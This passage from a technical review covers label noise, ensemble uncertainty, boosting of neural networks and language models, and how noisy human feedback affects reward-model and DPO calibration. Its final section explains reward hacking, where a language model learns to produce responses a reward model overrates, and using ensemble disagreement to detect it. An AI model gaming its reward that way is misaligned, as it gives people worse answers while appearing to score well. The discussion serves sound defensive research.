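Disagreement can't reveal an error that every member makes. Medical imaging is a plausible example. Developers sometimes use software to extract labels from written radiology reports, which *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* names as a source of label noise. Suppose the software misreads a common phrase and marks thousands of healthy patients as having pneumonia. Every member trains on those labels and learns that such images show pneumonia. If they all predict a 0.98 probability of pneumonia for a healthy patient, the knowledge uncertainty is zero and the data uncertainty is only 0.10 nats, even though the prediction is wrong.

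Adding members or bagging would not help, because each bagged sample contains about the same proportion of these wrong labels as the full dataset. The members train separately, but as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, networks trained on the same data are not statistically independent when the data itself is treated as random. The same applies to reward models trained on the same human comparisons.

We can split each member's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Disagreement between members depends only on their individual parts, so it does not measure the shared part. Averaging many members removes most of the individual error but none of the shared error. *Wrong Together* (2026) found that 58% of the error variance was shared among language models that simulate how people in different countries answer questions. If the remaining 42% is independent between models, averaging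 ten of them leaves 62% of the original error variance, and averaging any number leaves at least 58%.

Much of the shared error was the same for every country, so it largely cancelled in comparisons between countries. Disagreement predicted errors in these comparisons fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for errors in the answers themselves. But 63.7% of the comparisons on which the simulation gave a clear answer were invalid, and keeping the 80% with the least disagreement lowered this only to 54.8%.

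Ensemble members can also share errors because of the model rather than the labels. On Long and Servedio's four-point sample, all boosters that minimise the same convex loss with linear scores reach the same minimum, so an ensemble of them has no disagreement. With the squared hinge loss, every member gives the penalisers, which are certainly positive, a 0.48 probability of being positive. The decomposition therefore gives these points 0.69 nats of data uncertainty and no knowledge uncertainty. Even with 10% label noise, the true data uncertainty of the recorded labels is only 0.33 nats.

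Jiménez and colleagues show the same confusion in a neural ensemble. In one part of their synthetic problem, the correct curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise. All the networks smoothed over the oscillations in the same way, so the ensemble estimated high data uncertainty and low knowledge uncertainty, the reverse of the truth. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports a similar shared bias in networks for particle physics. That bias shrank significantly only when the networks became more flexible, but in the pneumonia example, more flexible members would only fit the wrong labels more closely.

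A small batch of checked labels would expose the pneumonia problem if it included some of the affected patients. Another option is to train some members on labels from a different source, such as doctors who look at the images directly. If those members predict 0.05 where the others predict 0.98, the knowledge uncertainty rises from zero to 0.54 nats. This works only if the two sources make different mistakes.

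## Does boosting work with neural networks and language models?

Boosting needs base learners that make mistakes on the training data, and a large neural network may make none. If AdaBoost's first base learner gets every recorded label right, its weighted error is zero, so its vote gets infinite weight and there are no mistakes to emphasise in the next round. Gradient boosting has the same problem because the errors left for the next model to fit are all close to zero.

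One could still change the example weights and train another network, hoping that it turns out differently. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights change what a network learns. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to the share of test photographs that a network labelled as dogs. The result was similar when 5% of the training labels were flipped, because the networks could fit the flipped labels too.

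On an average test photograph, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote over nine seeds. They still suggest that a boosted ensemble of such networks would behave much like an ensemble of independently trained ones.

### Why the weights stop mattering

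Like a boosted ensemble, a network that fits every training label can keep lowering its log loss by making its scores larger. For a large margin m, log loss is close to exp(-m), so multiplying it by a weight c is the same as lowering m by ln c. A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering the margin by 5.5, which is a large change if the margins are around 5 but negligible if they are around 500.

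Suppose there are two training points, a positive one at x = 1 and a negative one at x = -1, and the score is sx + b. If the positive point has a weight of 256 and the negative point a weight of 1, the exponential loss for any given s is lowest at b = 2.77, which puts the boundary at x = -2.77/s. At s = 5 the boundary is at -0.55, about halfway from the midpoint to the negative point. At s = 50 it is at -0.055, close to the midpoint, where equal weights would put it. As training increases s, the boundary therefore moves towards the "max-margin" position, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

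*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this effect theoretically. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, including methods that keep raising the weights of high-loss examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with log loss still ends up at the max-margin boundary if no training input is a linear combination of the others, the weights settle at values above zero and the training steps are small enough.

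For squared error, they proved a similar result for very wide neural networks. The intuition comes from the linear case, where each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the model's coefficients. Only one model reachable this way fits all the labels, so the example weights affect the course of training but not the final model. The proof doesn't cover wide networks trained with unregularised log loss, so for those the main evidence is experimental.

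This problem affects both boosting and methods that give suspicious labels less weight. Lowering a label's weight from 1 to 0.01 shifts its margin by only 4.6, so a network that trains for long enough will probably memorise the label anyway.

### How to make the weights matter again

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights by ending training while the scores are still small. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the predictions of the most unevenly weighted models took over 100 passes to settle. Weights can therefore still affect the predictions of a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

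A penalty on the squared size of the network's coefficients also restored some of the effect, because it keeps the scores from growing. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not restore any of it. Zhai and colleagues show that unless a penalty is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse, the result stays close to that of unweighted training without a penalty.

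With either remedy, how much the weights matter depends on an unrelated setting. In the two-point example, doubling s halves the shift of the boundary. So when a boosting formula sets a weight to 3, that doesn't determine how much the weight will affect the next network.

Another option is a loss that falls more slowly than log loss at large margins. With a loss of 1/m, a weight of 256 would put the boundary in the two-point example at -0.88 however large s became. Zhai and colleagues discuss losses of this type as a possible solution.

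Removing examples also works, because the theory applies only when every weight stays above zero. When Byrd and Lipton left out part of one class, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class. A booster can therefore draw a new training set for each network, with heavily weighted examples more likely to be included. The network will get some of the left-out examples wrong, which gives the booster errors to use again. Some independent ensembles of reward models also drop examples, but at random. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), for example, gives each comparison a weight of 0 or 2. However, when a booster leaves out a mislabelled example, a good network will probably not predict its wrong label. The booster counts this as an error, raises the example's weight, and is likely to include it in the next set.

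### A high loss can mean two things

Many methods for noisy labels do the opposite of boosting and reduce the influence of examples with a high loss. In co-teaching, a method from 2018, two networks train side by side, and each learns only from the examples with the lowest loss under the other network.

Suppose a training set contains a blurred photograph of a dog, correctly labelled "dog", and a sharp photograph of a cat, wrongly labelled "dog". The current model gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 for both:

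| | Blurred dog, labelled "dog" | Sharp cat, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| AdaBoost weight before rescaling | 3 | 3 |
| Boosting's response | Emphasise | Emphasise |
| Co-teaching's likely response | Leave out | Leave out |
| Best response | Emphasise | Leave out |

Each method handles only one of the two photographs correctly. No rule that uses only the current loss can handle both correctly, because it can't distinguish them, and RobustBoost can't distinguish them either.

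More labels could separate the blurred dog from the sharp cat. If people mistake the blurred dog for a cat 30% of the time, a majority of five new annotators will call it a dog 84% of the time, while nearly everyone will call the sharp cat a cat. This assumes that the annotators make mistakes independently.

A small set of checked labels can also help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) mentions learning to reweight, a 2018 method that adjusts the weights during training. It gives an example weight only if a training step on that example would lower the loss on the checked set. Training on the mislabelled cat would probably raise that loss. Training on the blurred dog would lower it if the checked set contains similar photographs, but a small set may not contain any.

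*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to detect wrong labels. One uses each example's loss after training. Another, AUM, measures how much more probability the model gives the recorded label than the most likely alternative, averaged over training. Two others, CleanLab and Consensus, use models that weren't trained on the example in question, so memorisation can't hide an error. But these models can also give a correct label a low probability when the example is unusual, as with a blurred image of a dog if such images are rare in the training data.

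To fix this, they calibrate the models on held-out data before using them to look for wrong labels. In an artificial dataset where one class made up 10% of the examples, the ten labels that an uncalibrated detector rated most likely to be wrong all belonged to the small class, although each class had five wrong labels. After calibration, the detector flagged examples from both classes. On 19 datasets labelled by crude rules, such as calling a review positive if it contains the word "pleasant", calibrated detectors were significantly better at choosing which examples to keep for training a new model.

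Ordinary calibration wouldn't separate the two photographs, though, because it adjusts equal probabilities for the same label equally. Blurred photographs would need a separate calibration. If 40% of the checked blurred photographs with a 0.1 probability of "dog" turn out to be dogs, compared with 1% of the sharp ones, the blurred dog's label becomes much more plausible than the cat's.

### AdaBoost for language models

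In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) adapted AdaBoost to language models that answer questions, aiming to combine several weak models into a better teacher for a stronger one. Using weak models to teach a stronger one is meant to simulate a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *EnsemW2S* gives every answer token in the training data its own weight and draws tokens in proportion to these weights. It trains a copy of the weak model on the drawn tokens only, calculates the copy's weighted error e over all the tokens, and raises the weights of those it got wrong. The copy's vote is

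ln((1-e)/e) - ln((1-e₀)/e₀),

where e₀ is the error of the pretrained model before any of this training. A new model therefore gets a positive vote if it beats the pretrained model, even if it gets most tokens wrong. The usual version of AdaBoost for c classes adds ln(c-1) instead. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that would give models with errors of 0.3 and 0.5 votes of 11.7 and 10.8, which barely distinguishes them.

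The new formula also changes how strongly the method concentrates on mistakes. In ordinary AdaBoost, the examples that the latest model got wrong hold half of the weight after every update. With the new formula, they hold a share equal to e₀. If e₀ is 0.4 and every new model has a weighted error of 0.3, each round multiplies the weight of a token the model got wrong by 1.56, relative to a token it got right. By the fifth model, a token that all four earlier models got wrong has 5.9 times the weight of a token they all got right. Agrawal and colleagues use at most five rounds, which limits how much weight a wrong answer in the training data can gain.

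They boosted models with 3 billion parameters and used their combined answers to train a student with 7 billion. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the "hard" rows, the weak models trained only on easier questions:

| Test | One weak model | Boosted weak models | Student of one weak model | Student of boosted models | Strong model trained on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
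| ARC, hard | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Quartz (qualitative reasoning) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Quartz, hard | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Mathematics | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, hard | 33.0 | 37.0 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |

Boosting improved every result, usually by one to four points. But the baseline was a single weak model, so some of the gain may come from averaging several models. An ensemble of the same size, with each model trained independently, would be a better baseline for judging the reweighting.

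### Correcting the previous model's tokens

*LLMBoost* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with other ensembles. The method chains two or three language models so that each can use the internal calculations of the one before it. Wherever the earlier model chose a wrong token, the next one is trained with an extra loss. In its simplest form, this loss is -ln(a/(a+b)), where a is the probability that the new model gives to the recorded token and b is the probability it gives to the earlier model's choice.

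A boosted pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models averaged 71.5% accuracy on four arithmetic tests, compared with 69.8% for a vote between two models and 68.2% for a single model. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the figures were 80.2%, 78.0% and 77.5%. The advantage over voting may come from the connections between the models as well as the focus on errors.

If the recorded token is wrong and the earlier model chose the right one, the extra loss penalises the right answer, adding 2.9 to the loss when a = 0.05 and b = 0.9. Chen and colleagues prove that a new model can reduce the ensemble's error if it predicts the remaining error well enough, but in training, "error" again means disagreement with the recorded tokens.

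*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) applies gradient boosting to adapters, small sets of parameters added to a language model. Each step selects the group of datasets with the largest training error and fits a new adapter to one minus the probability of each recorded label. It then adds a tenth of that adapter's output to the ensemble. A group with many wrong labels would tend to have a large training error, so the method could repeatedly select the noisiest groups.

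Boosting can also guide the choice of training data without producing an ensemble. *Escaping Collapse* (2025) interprets a method for training on machine-written answers as a form of boosting, because the method shifts weight towards difficult prompts.

The main experiments on *EnsemW2S* and *LLMBoost* measure accuracy. They don't add wrong labels to the boosted models' training data or test whether the ensembles' probabilities are calibrated.

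### Boosting on comparisons

RankBoost, which Freund, Raj Iyer, Schapire and Yoram Singer published in 2003, applies boosting to comparisons instead of labels. It gives each comparison a weight and fits a simple scoring rule, such as "1 if the response cites a source, otherwise 0". Let r be the weighted average, over all comparisons, of the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. The rule's vote then has weight 0.5 ln((1+r)/(1-r)).

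Suppose there are ten equally weighted comparisons. In five, only the preferred response cites a source, in two only the rejected one does, and in three there is no difference. Then r = 0.3 and the rule's vote is 0.31. Before rescaling, the weights of the two comparisons that contradict the rule are multiplied by 1.36, the weights of the five that fit it are multiplied by 0.73, and the other three stay the same. A response's final reward is the sum of its scores from each rule, each multiplied by that rule's vote.

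RankBoost minimises exp(-d), where d is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. *RewardUQ* (2026) gives the usual loss for reward models as the log loss of the Bradley-Terry model, ln(1 + exp(-d)). These losses weight a comparison the same way AdaBoost and LogitBoost, respectively, weight an example with margin d, so the weight of an accidental pick can grow without limit under RankBoost but never exceeds 1 under Bradley-Terry.

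RankBoost's ideal reward difference is half of Bradley-Terry's, just as AdaBoost's ideal score is half the log-odds. If people choose response A over B 80% of the time, putting RankBoost's ideal difference into the Bradley-Terry formula without doubling it would give a probability of 67%.

Long and Servedio's four-point sample can also arise with comparisons. Suppose each response has two numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. If the four points are the differences in features between the preferred and rejected responses, and 10% of the preference labels are wrong, training with either loss misranks half of the comparisons. Adding a constant term to the reward can't help, because it cancels out of every difference. A large reward model has many more features, so it may avoid this failure.

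### Reward models trained in stages

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent equivalent to boosted reward models. The ensemble is meant to represent disagreements between people instead of only the majority's view. It is "pairwise calibrated" if the weighted share of its reward models that score response A above response B equals the share of annotators who prefer A.

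Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A to B. A single reward model that ranks A above B represents this as 100%, which is 30 points too high. The next model trains on the remaining errors, so it learns to rank B above A in cases like this one. Weighting the two models 0.7 and 0.3 then matches the annotators exactly. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments, the ensembles had lower error than the best possible single reward model.

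The ensemble is calibrated to the recorded picks, which can include mistakes. If everyone agrees that A is better but 20% of picks are accidental mistakes, a perfectly calibrated ensemble gives 20% of its weight to reward models that prefer B, and so represents the mistakes as a minority opinion.

Halpern and colleagues also offer a way to remove extreme reward models, but it may not catch this. Suppose five equally weighted models each prefer the worse response in a different fifth of the comparisons. Each disagrees with 32% of the recorded picks, while the best possible model disagrees with 20%. Their guarantee only covers the removal of models that disagree more than twice as often as the best one, so it wouldn't apply to any of these five.

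### Changing the weights of comparisons

Other methods keep a single reward model and learn how much weight to give each comparison. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this to handle both noisy preference labels and comparisons of unequal importance. These aims can conflict, as they did for the two photographs, because a comparison that the model predicts poorly may be either especially informative or mislabelled. The weights also need to take effect before the model has fitted every comparison, so it should help that developers often train reward models for only one pass through the data.

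*WPO* (2024), which trains a language model directly on preference comparisons, gives less weight to responses that the current model would be unlikely to write. This weighting does not target label errors, so a wrong pick between two likely responses keeps its full weight.

No published study appears to have tested whether boosted reward models stay calibrated to people's true preferences when some of the recorded choices are wrong. *RewardUQ* surveys uncertainty methods and covers independent ensembles, Bayesian approximations and models that predict their own variance, but not boosted reward models. A direct test would flip the labels on a known share of the training comparisons, train boosted and independent ensembles of the same size, and measure the calibration of both on comparisons with checked labels.

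## What does noisy human feedback do to calibration?

People who compare the same two responses often disagree about which one is better. If they chose at random, they would agree half the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), paid labelers comparing summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 73% agreement among the labelers who supplied its training data and 77% among a separate group.

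Agreement depends heavily on the task. It was close to 80% on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). In *HREF* (2024), where four people judged every pair, it averaged 67% and ranged from 60% to 74% across task types. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, three raters agreed 58% of the time on average, and two of them agreed no more often than they would have by chance.

In the summary data, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time. If all disagreement came from independent slips, each person would pick the wrong summary about 17% of the time, and the majority pick of three labelers would agree with the researchers 78% of the time, close to the observed 77%. If people instead agreed on some pairs and picked at random on the rest, the majority would do no better than one labeler, because a majority of random picks is still random. But the data don't prove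 that the disagreements are slips, because the agreement rates would be almost identical if five people in six really preferred the same summary in every pair.

### Slips, near-ties and real differences

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that looks like a labeling mistake. Someone asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the recorded preference was for "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. In another example, someone asked for a running routine and both responses only asked what kind they wanted, so the two were nearly tied.

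Other disagreements reflect differences in what people want from a response. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One has 356 words and the other 53, and a person could reasonably prefer either length. In the two datasets they studied, annotators had diverging preferences on 39% and 24% of pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed over 75% of the disagreements at least partly to individual preferences or unclear prompts. The level of detail played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other.

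If three out of four raters prefer response A, a reward model that gives A a probability of 0.75 is calibrated to the raters, and no label is wrong. A constant flip rate q describes such a pair poorly because it treats the fourth rater's pick as a mistake. It also has no effect at an exact tie, where swapping labels still leaves each response preferred 50% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for near-ties without a flip rate, since it predicts an almost even split when the rewards are similar. A constant flip rate is only needed for slips that people make even when one response is clearly better.

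Slips may not be symmetric either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who contradicted themselves when scoring items from 0 to 100. One annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 for harm. In the harm data, the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

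This would bias the noise towards "harmless". But some of the correlation may come from the scale itself, because a person who scores everything 100 can't be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

### How noise enters reward training

Each recorded pick pulls the reward difference towards the picked response. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the strength of the pull is the probability the model currently gives the opposite pick. Suppose the model scores A above B by 3. A pick for A then pulls the difference up with a strength of 0.05, and a pick for B pulls it down with a strength of 0.95. If everyone prefers A but 20% of picks are mistakes, the average upward pull is 0.04 and the average downward pull is 0.19. The difference shrinks until the two pulls balance at about 1.4, the ceiling calculated earlier for 20%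 noise.

When a labeler slips on a comparison unlike any other, there are no similar, correctly labeled comparisons to offset the error, so a large model can memorise it. Collecting comparisons through rankings can make this worse. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons. If a labeler accidentally puts the worst of nine responses first, eight of those comparisons are wrong. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* found that shuffling all the comparisons into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together solved this, though it doesn't correct any slips.

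### Two corrections for DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It defines a response's reward as β times the natural logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since this training began. Suppose training has made response A four times as likely and response B half as likely. The ratio of A's probability to B's has grown eightfold, so with β = 0.1 the reward difference is 0.1 × ln 8, or 0.21. The Bradley-Terry formula converts this difference into a 55% probability that people prefer A. DPO minimises the log loss of these probabilities on people's recorded choices.

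Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse two corrections for a known flip rate q. If L is the loss on the recorded order and L' is the loss on the reverse order, then

conservative loss = (1-q)L + qL'

robust loss = ((1-q)L - qL')/(1-2q).

The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is label smoothing applied to comparisons. The robust loss is backward correction, so its average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the true order. The table shows the probability that each method would give to response A with an ideal fit and q set to 0.2:

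| Pair | Recorded picks for A | Correct probability | Ordinary DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 20% slips | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Exact tie | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three in four prefer A, no slips | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The robust loss gives the correct probability when the disagreement comes from slips, but when a real minority of 25% disagrees, it estimates that minority at 8%. The conservative loss is further from the correct probability than ordinary DPO in the first and third rows.

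As with ordinary labels, the conservative loss limits memorisation but the robust loss doesn't. The robust loss adds q/(1-2q) to the gradient weight of every recorded preference, so it trains harder than ordinary DPO on flipped pairs as well as correct ones. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that correct pairs outnumber flipped ones, so the average update is still in the right direction.

They also prove a bound on the error of robust DPO for a simplified class of language models. According to this bound, reaching a given accuracy takes about 1/(1-2q)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or 2.8 times at q = 0.2 and 25 times at q = 0.4.

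In their main experiment, a small language model learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of them flipped. A separate classifier supplied the true rewards, with 1 as roughly the best possible score:

| Training method | Ordinary loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss | Ordinary loss, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

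The robust loss did best both times, while the conservative loss helped only with a separate reward model. The conditions suited the robust loss, because the flips were random and Chowdhury and colleagues had removed near-ties from the data. On real comparisons from Anthropic, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, robust DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 51%, versus 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. None of these tests measured whether the preference probabilities were calibrated.

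*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also found that flipped pairs harm DPO. Its alternative, Dr. DPO, has a parameter that controls how much each pair counts and doesn't use a flip rate. The default value worked well in the paper's experiments, but other data may require a search for a better one.

### Accuracy can survive noise that ruins the probabilities

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how fast accuracy falls when nothing corrects for the noise. Their analysis covers DPO and related losses, and assumes that training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice. They represent the training examples as two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to one half.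 Going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples narrows the gap between that flip rate and one half almost eightfold.

They tested this by training Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI system's behaviour, with up to half of the labels flipped. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 3.6 times as far apart for one behaviour as for the other. Accuracy on the well-separated behaviour held up at higher flip rates, while accuracy on the other soon began to fall almost linearly as more labels were flipped.

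Im and Li measure only how often the preferred response gets the higher reward. As with ordinary labels, the probabilities can be badly off even when the preferred response always gets the higher reward.

A second kind of noise divides every true reward difference by a constant before people make their picks. If the constant is 2, a true difference of 3 produces 82% agreement instead of 95%. This noise has a similar effect on accuracy but needs a different correction. Multiplying the learned differences by 2 restores the correct probabilities, so temperature scaling on clean comparisons would work. With constant flips, the recorded rates level off at 1-q, which no single temperature can correct.

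### Turning preference strength into soft labels

Wang and colleagues tried to estimate which preference labels are wrong. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic comparisons in different random orders and, for each pair, averaged the models' reward differences between the recorded winner and loser. They call this average the "preference strength". It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the reward models contradicted these labels even though they had trained on them.

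GPT-4 judged a validation set as a check on the measure. It agreed with 96% of the recorded picks in the group with the highest preference strength, 54% in the group closest to zero and 16% in the lowest group. New reward models trained on only the 20% of pairs with the lowest strength did worse than chance.

One of their methods replaces each recorded pick with a soft label, the Bradley-Terry probability for its preference strength. The advice about studying has a strength of -5.86, so its label is 0.003 and training almost completely reverses the recorded pick. The two responses about running have a strength of 0.003 and a label of 0.50. A pair in which the picked response refuses to reveal a singer's home address has a strength of 9.16 and a label of 0.9999.

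The new reward model learns to reproduce these soft labels, so its probabilities are only as good as those of the ten earlier models. A negative strength can also mean either a mistake or a minority taste. If most people prefer long answers, the ten models will learn to prefer them too, and the method will reverse the picks of people who wanted short ones. The 25% of contradicted labels may therefore include real preferences as well as mistakes. Im and Li put the noise in this dataset at 25% to 30%, but only asking the people who made the picks could show how much of that is mistakes.

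### Are single reward models calibrated?

If a calibration test for a reward model always puts the recorded winner first, every pair has the same outcome. *RewardUQ* therefore counts each comparison twice, once in each order, with opposite labels.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Calibration was measured against crowdworkers' choices, so good calibration here includes correctly predicting their mistakes.

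Many developers record only the majority pick, which can make a reward model overconfident even when no label is wrong. If three annotators prefer A and one prefers B, the majority label is "A", so log loss is lowest at a probability of 1 instead of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels with ones trained on all the individual labels. In one dataset, on pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the average probability for the response with the higher reward was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all labels. On pairs that most annotators called ties, the averages were 0.66 and 0.58. A larger published reward model, Skywork, averaged 0.76 on these ties.

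Using all the labels made the models less extreme, but it didn't help them recognise divisive pairs. When Zhang and colleagues used a small reward difference as a sign that people would disagree strongly, the area under the ROC curve was between 0.44 and 0.49 on the two datasets, slightly worse than guessing. They then trained a model that predicts a spread of rewards for each response. This raised the area to 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and the model was about as accurate as before at predicting which response people would pick.

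*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured ECE on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, using labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. A baseline built on the language model Qwen-2.5-32B had an ECE of 26.7%. Two versions of the paper's method, which predicts probabilities for different levels of quality, had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2%. They were also more accurate, at 81% and 91% compared with the baseline's 70%, so higher accuracy may explain part of the improvement in ECE.

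In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared reward models on a popular benchmark and found that accuracy and calibration correlate strongly but not perfectly. They also show that calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on longer rankings.

For example, suppose raters rank three responses of different lengths, and half of them prefer shorter responses while the other half prefer longer ones. Each response then beats each other one 50% of the time, so a model that gives all three equal rewards is perfectly calibrated on pairs. The Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to longer rankings, would give each response a one-in-three chance of being a rater's favourite, even though no rater ranks the medium-length response first.

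### What happens to the language model

Training on feedback can also make a language model's confidence in its own answers less accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on part of a multiple-choice exam, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 before this training to 0.074 after it.

Label noise isn't necessary for this to happen. The standard objective maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Chowdhury and colleagues restate the known solution, which multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. For two responses, this means

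new odds = old odds × (odds that people prefer the first response)^(1/β).

Suppose a model gives answer A to a type of question 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and A is correct 60% of the time. If raters prefer A by three to one, the odds that the model answers A rise from 1.5 to 4.5 with β = 1, a probability of 82%. With β = 0.1, they rise to about 89,000 to one. The language model is then almost certain of an answer that is wrong 40% of the time, even if every label is an honest preference and the reward model is perfectly calibrated to the raters.

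Random slips make the final odds less extreme. If 20% of the labels are slips, the recorded preference for A falls from 75% to 65%, and with β = 0.1 the final odds are about 730 to one. Correcting the slips with the robust loss would restore the odds of 89,000 to one. Noise correction can therefore improve the reward model's calibration but worsen the language model's, unless developers also raise β.

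*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that the training objective affects calibration. They trained language models on questions with checkable answers, so no rater's opinion was involved, and found that ordinary reinforcement learning still harmed calibration. Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. They therefore had the model state its confidence and subtracted the Brier score of that confidence from the reward, which improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

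Human feedback can add a bias of its own. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), found that reward models gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, whether or not the responses were good. Even a small bias of this kind can have a large effect. If a reward model's scores correspond to a 60 to 40 preference for assured over cautious wording, and the language model initially uses each half the time, the formula with β = 0.1 gives assured wording 98% of the time. Leng and colleagues proposed adding examples with stated confidence to the reward model's training data, or adjusting the reward according to whether the stated confidence fits the quality of the response.

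Whether raters' preference for assured wording counts as label noise depends on what the labels are for. Their picks may accurately record what they liked, but many are wrong about which answer deserved more confidence. The experiments with flipped comparisons measured accuracy or reward, and the GPT-4 report didn't vary the noise in its feedback, so neither shows how much of the miscalibration comes from label noise and how much from the training objective. The training objective is the better-supported cause of overconfidence because it can make a model overconfident even with perfect labels, whereas labeling errors that are equally likely in either direction reduce confidence.

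## Do ensembles of reward models know when they are wrong?

An ensemble of reward models can detect errors that only some of its members make, but not errors that they all share. Both kinds matter because a language model trained to maximise reward learns to produce whatever scores highly, including responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Developers can use disagreement among the members as a warning that a response may be overrated.

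### How to build the ensemble

The most thorough method is to train several complete reward models with different random seeds, different samples of the data, or both. This takes a lot of compute and memory because each member of the ensemble needs its own copy of a large language model.

An ensemble takes less compute if its members share most of the network. A reward model consists of a language model, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small final part called the head, which turns those numbers into a reward. One can freeze the language model and train many heads on its output. But all the heads receive the same numbers, so none of them can distinguish a true claim from a false one if the numbers lack the information needed to do so.

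Giving each ensemble member its own adapters is a compromise that lets members process the same response differently. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

### Averaging or taking the lowest score

The simplest way to combine the members is to average their scores. More cautious rules take the lowest score, or subtract a penalty for the variance between members. Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

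| Response | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, -1 | 3.0 | -1 | 1.0 |
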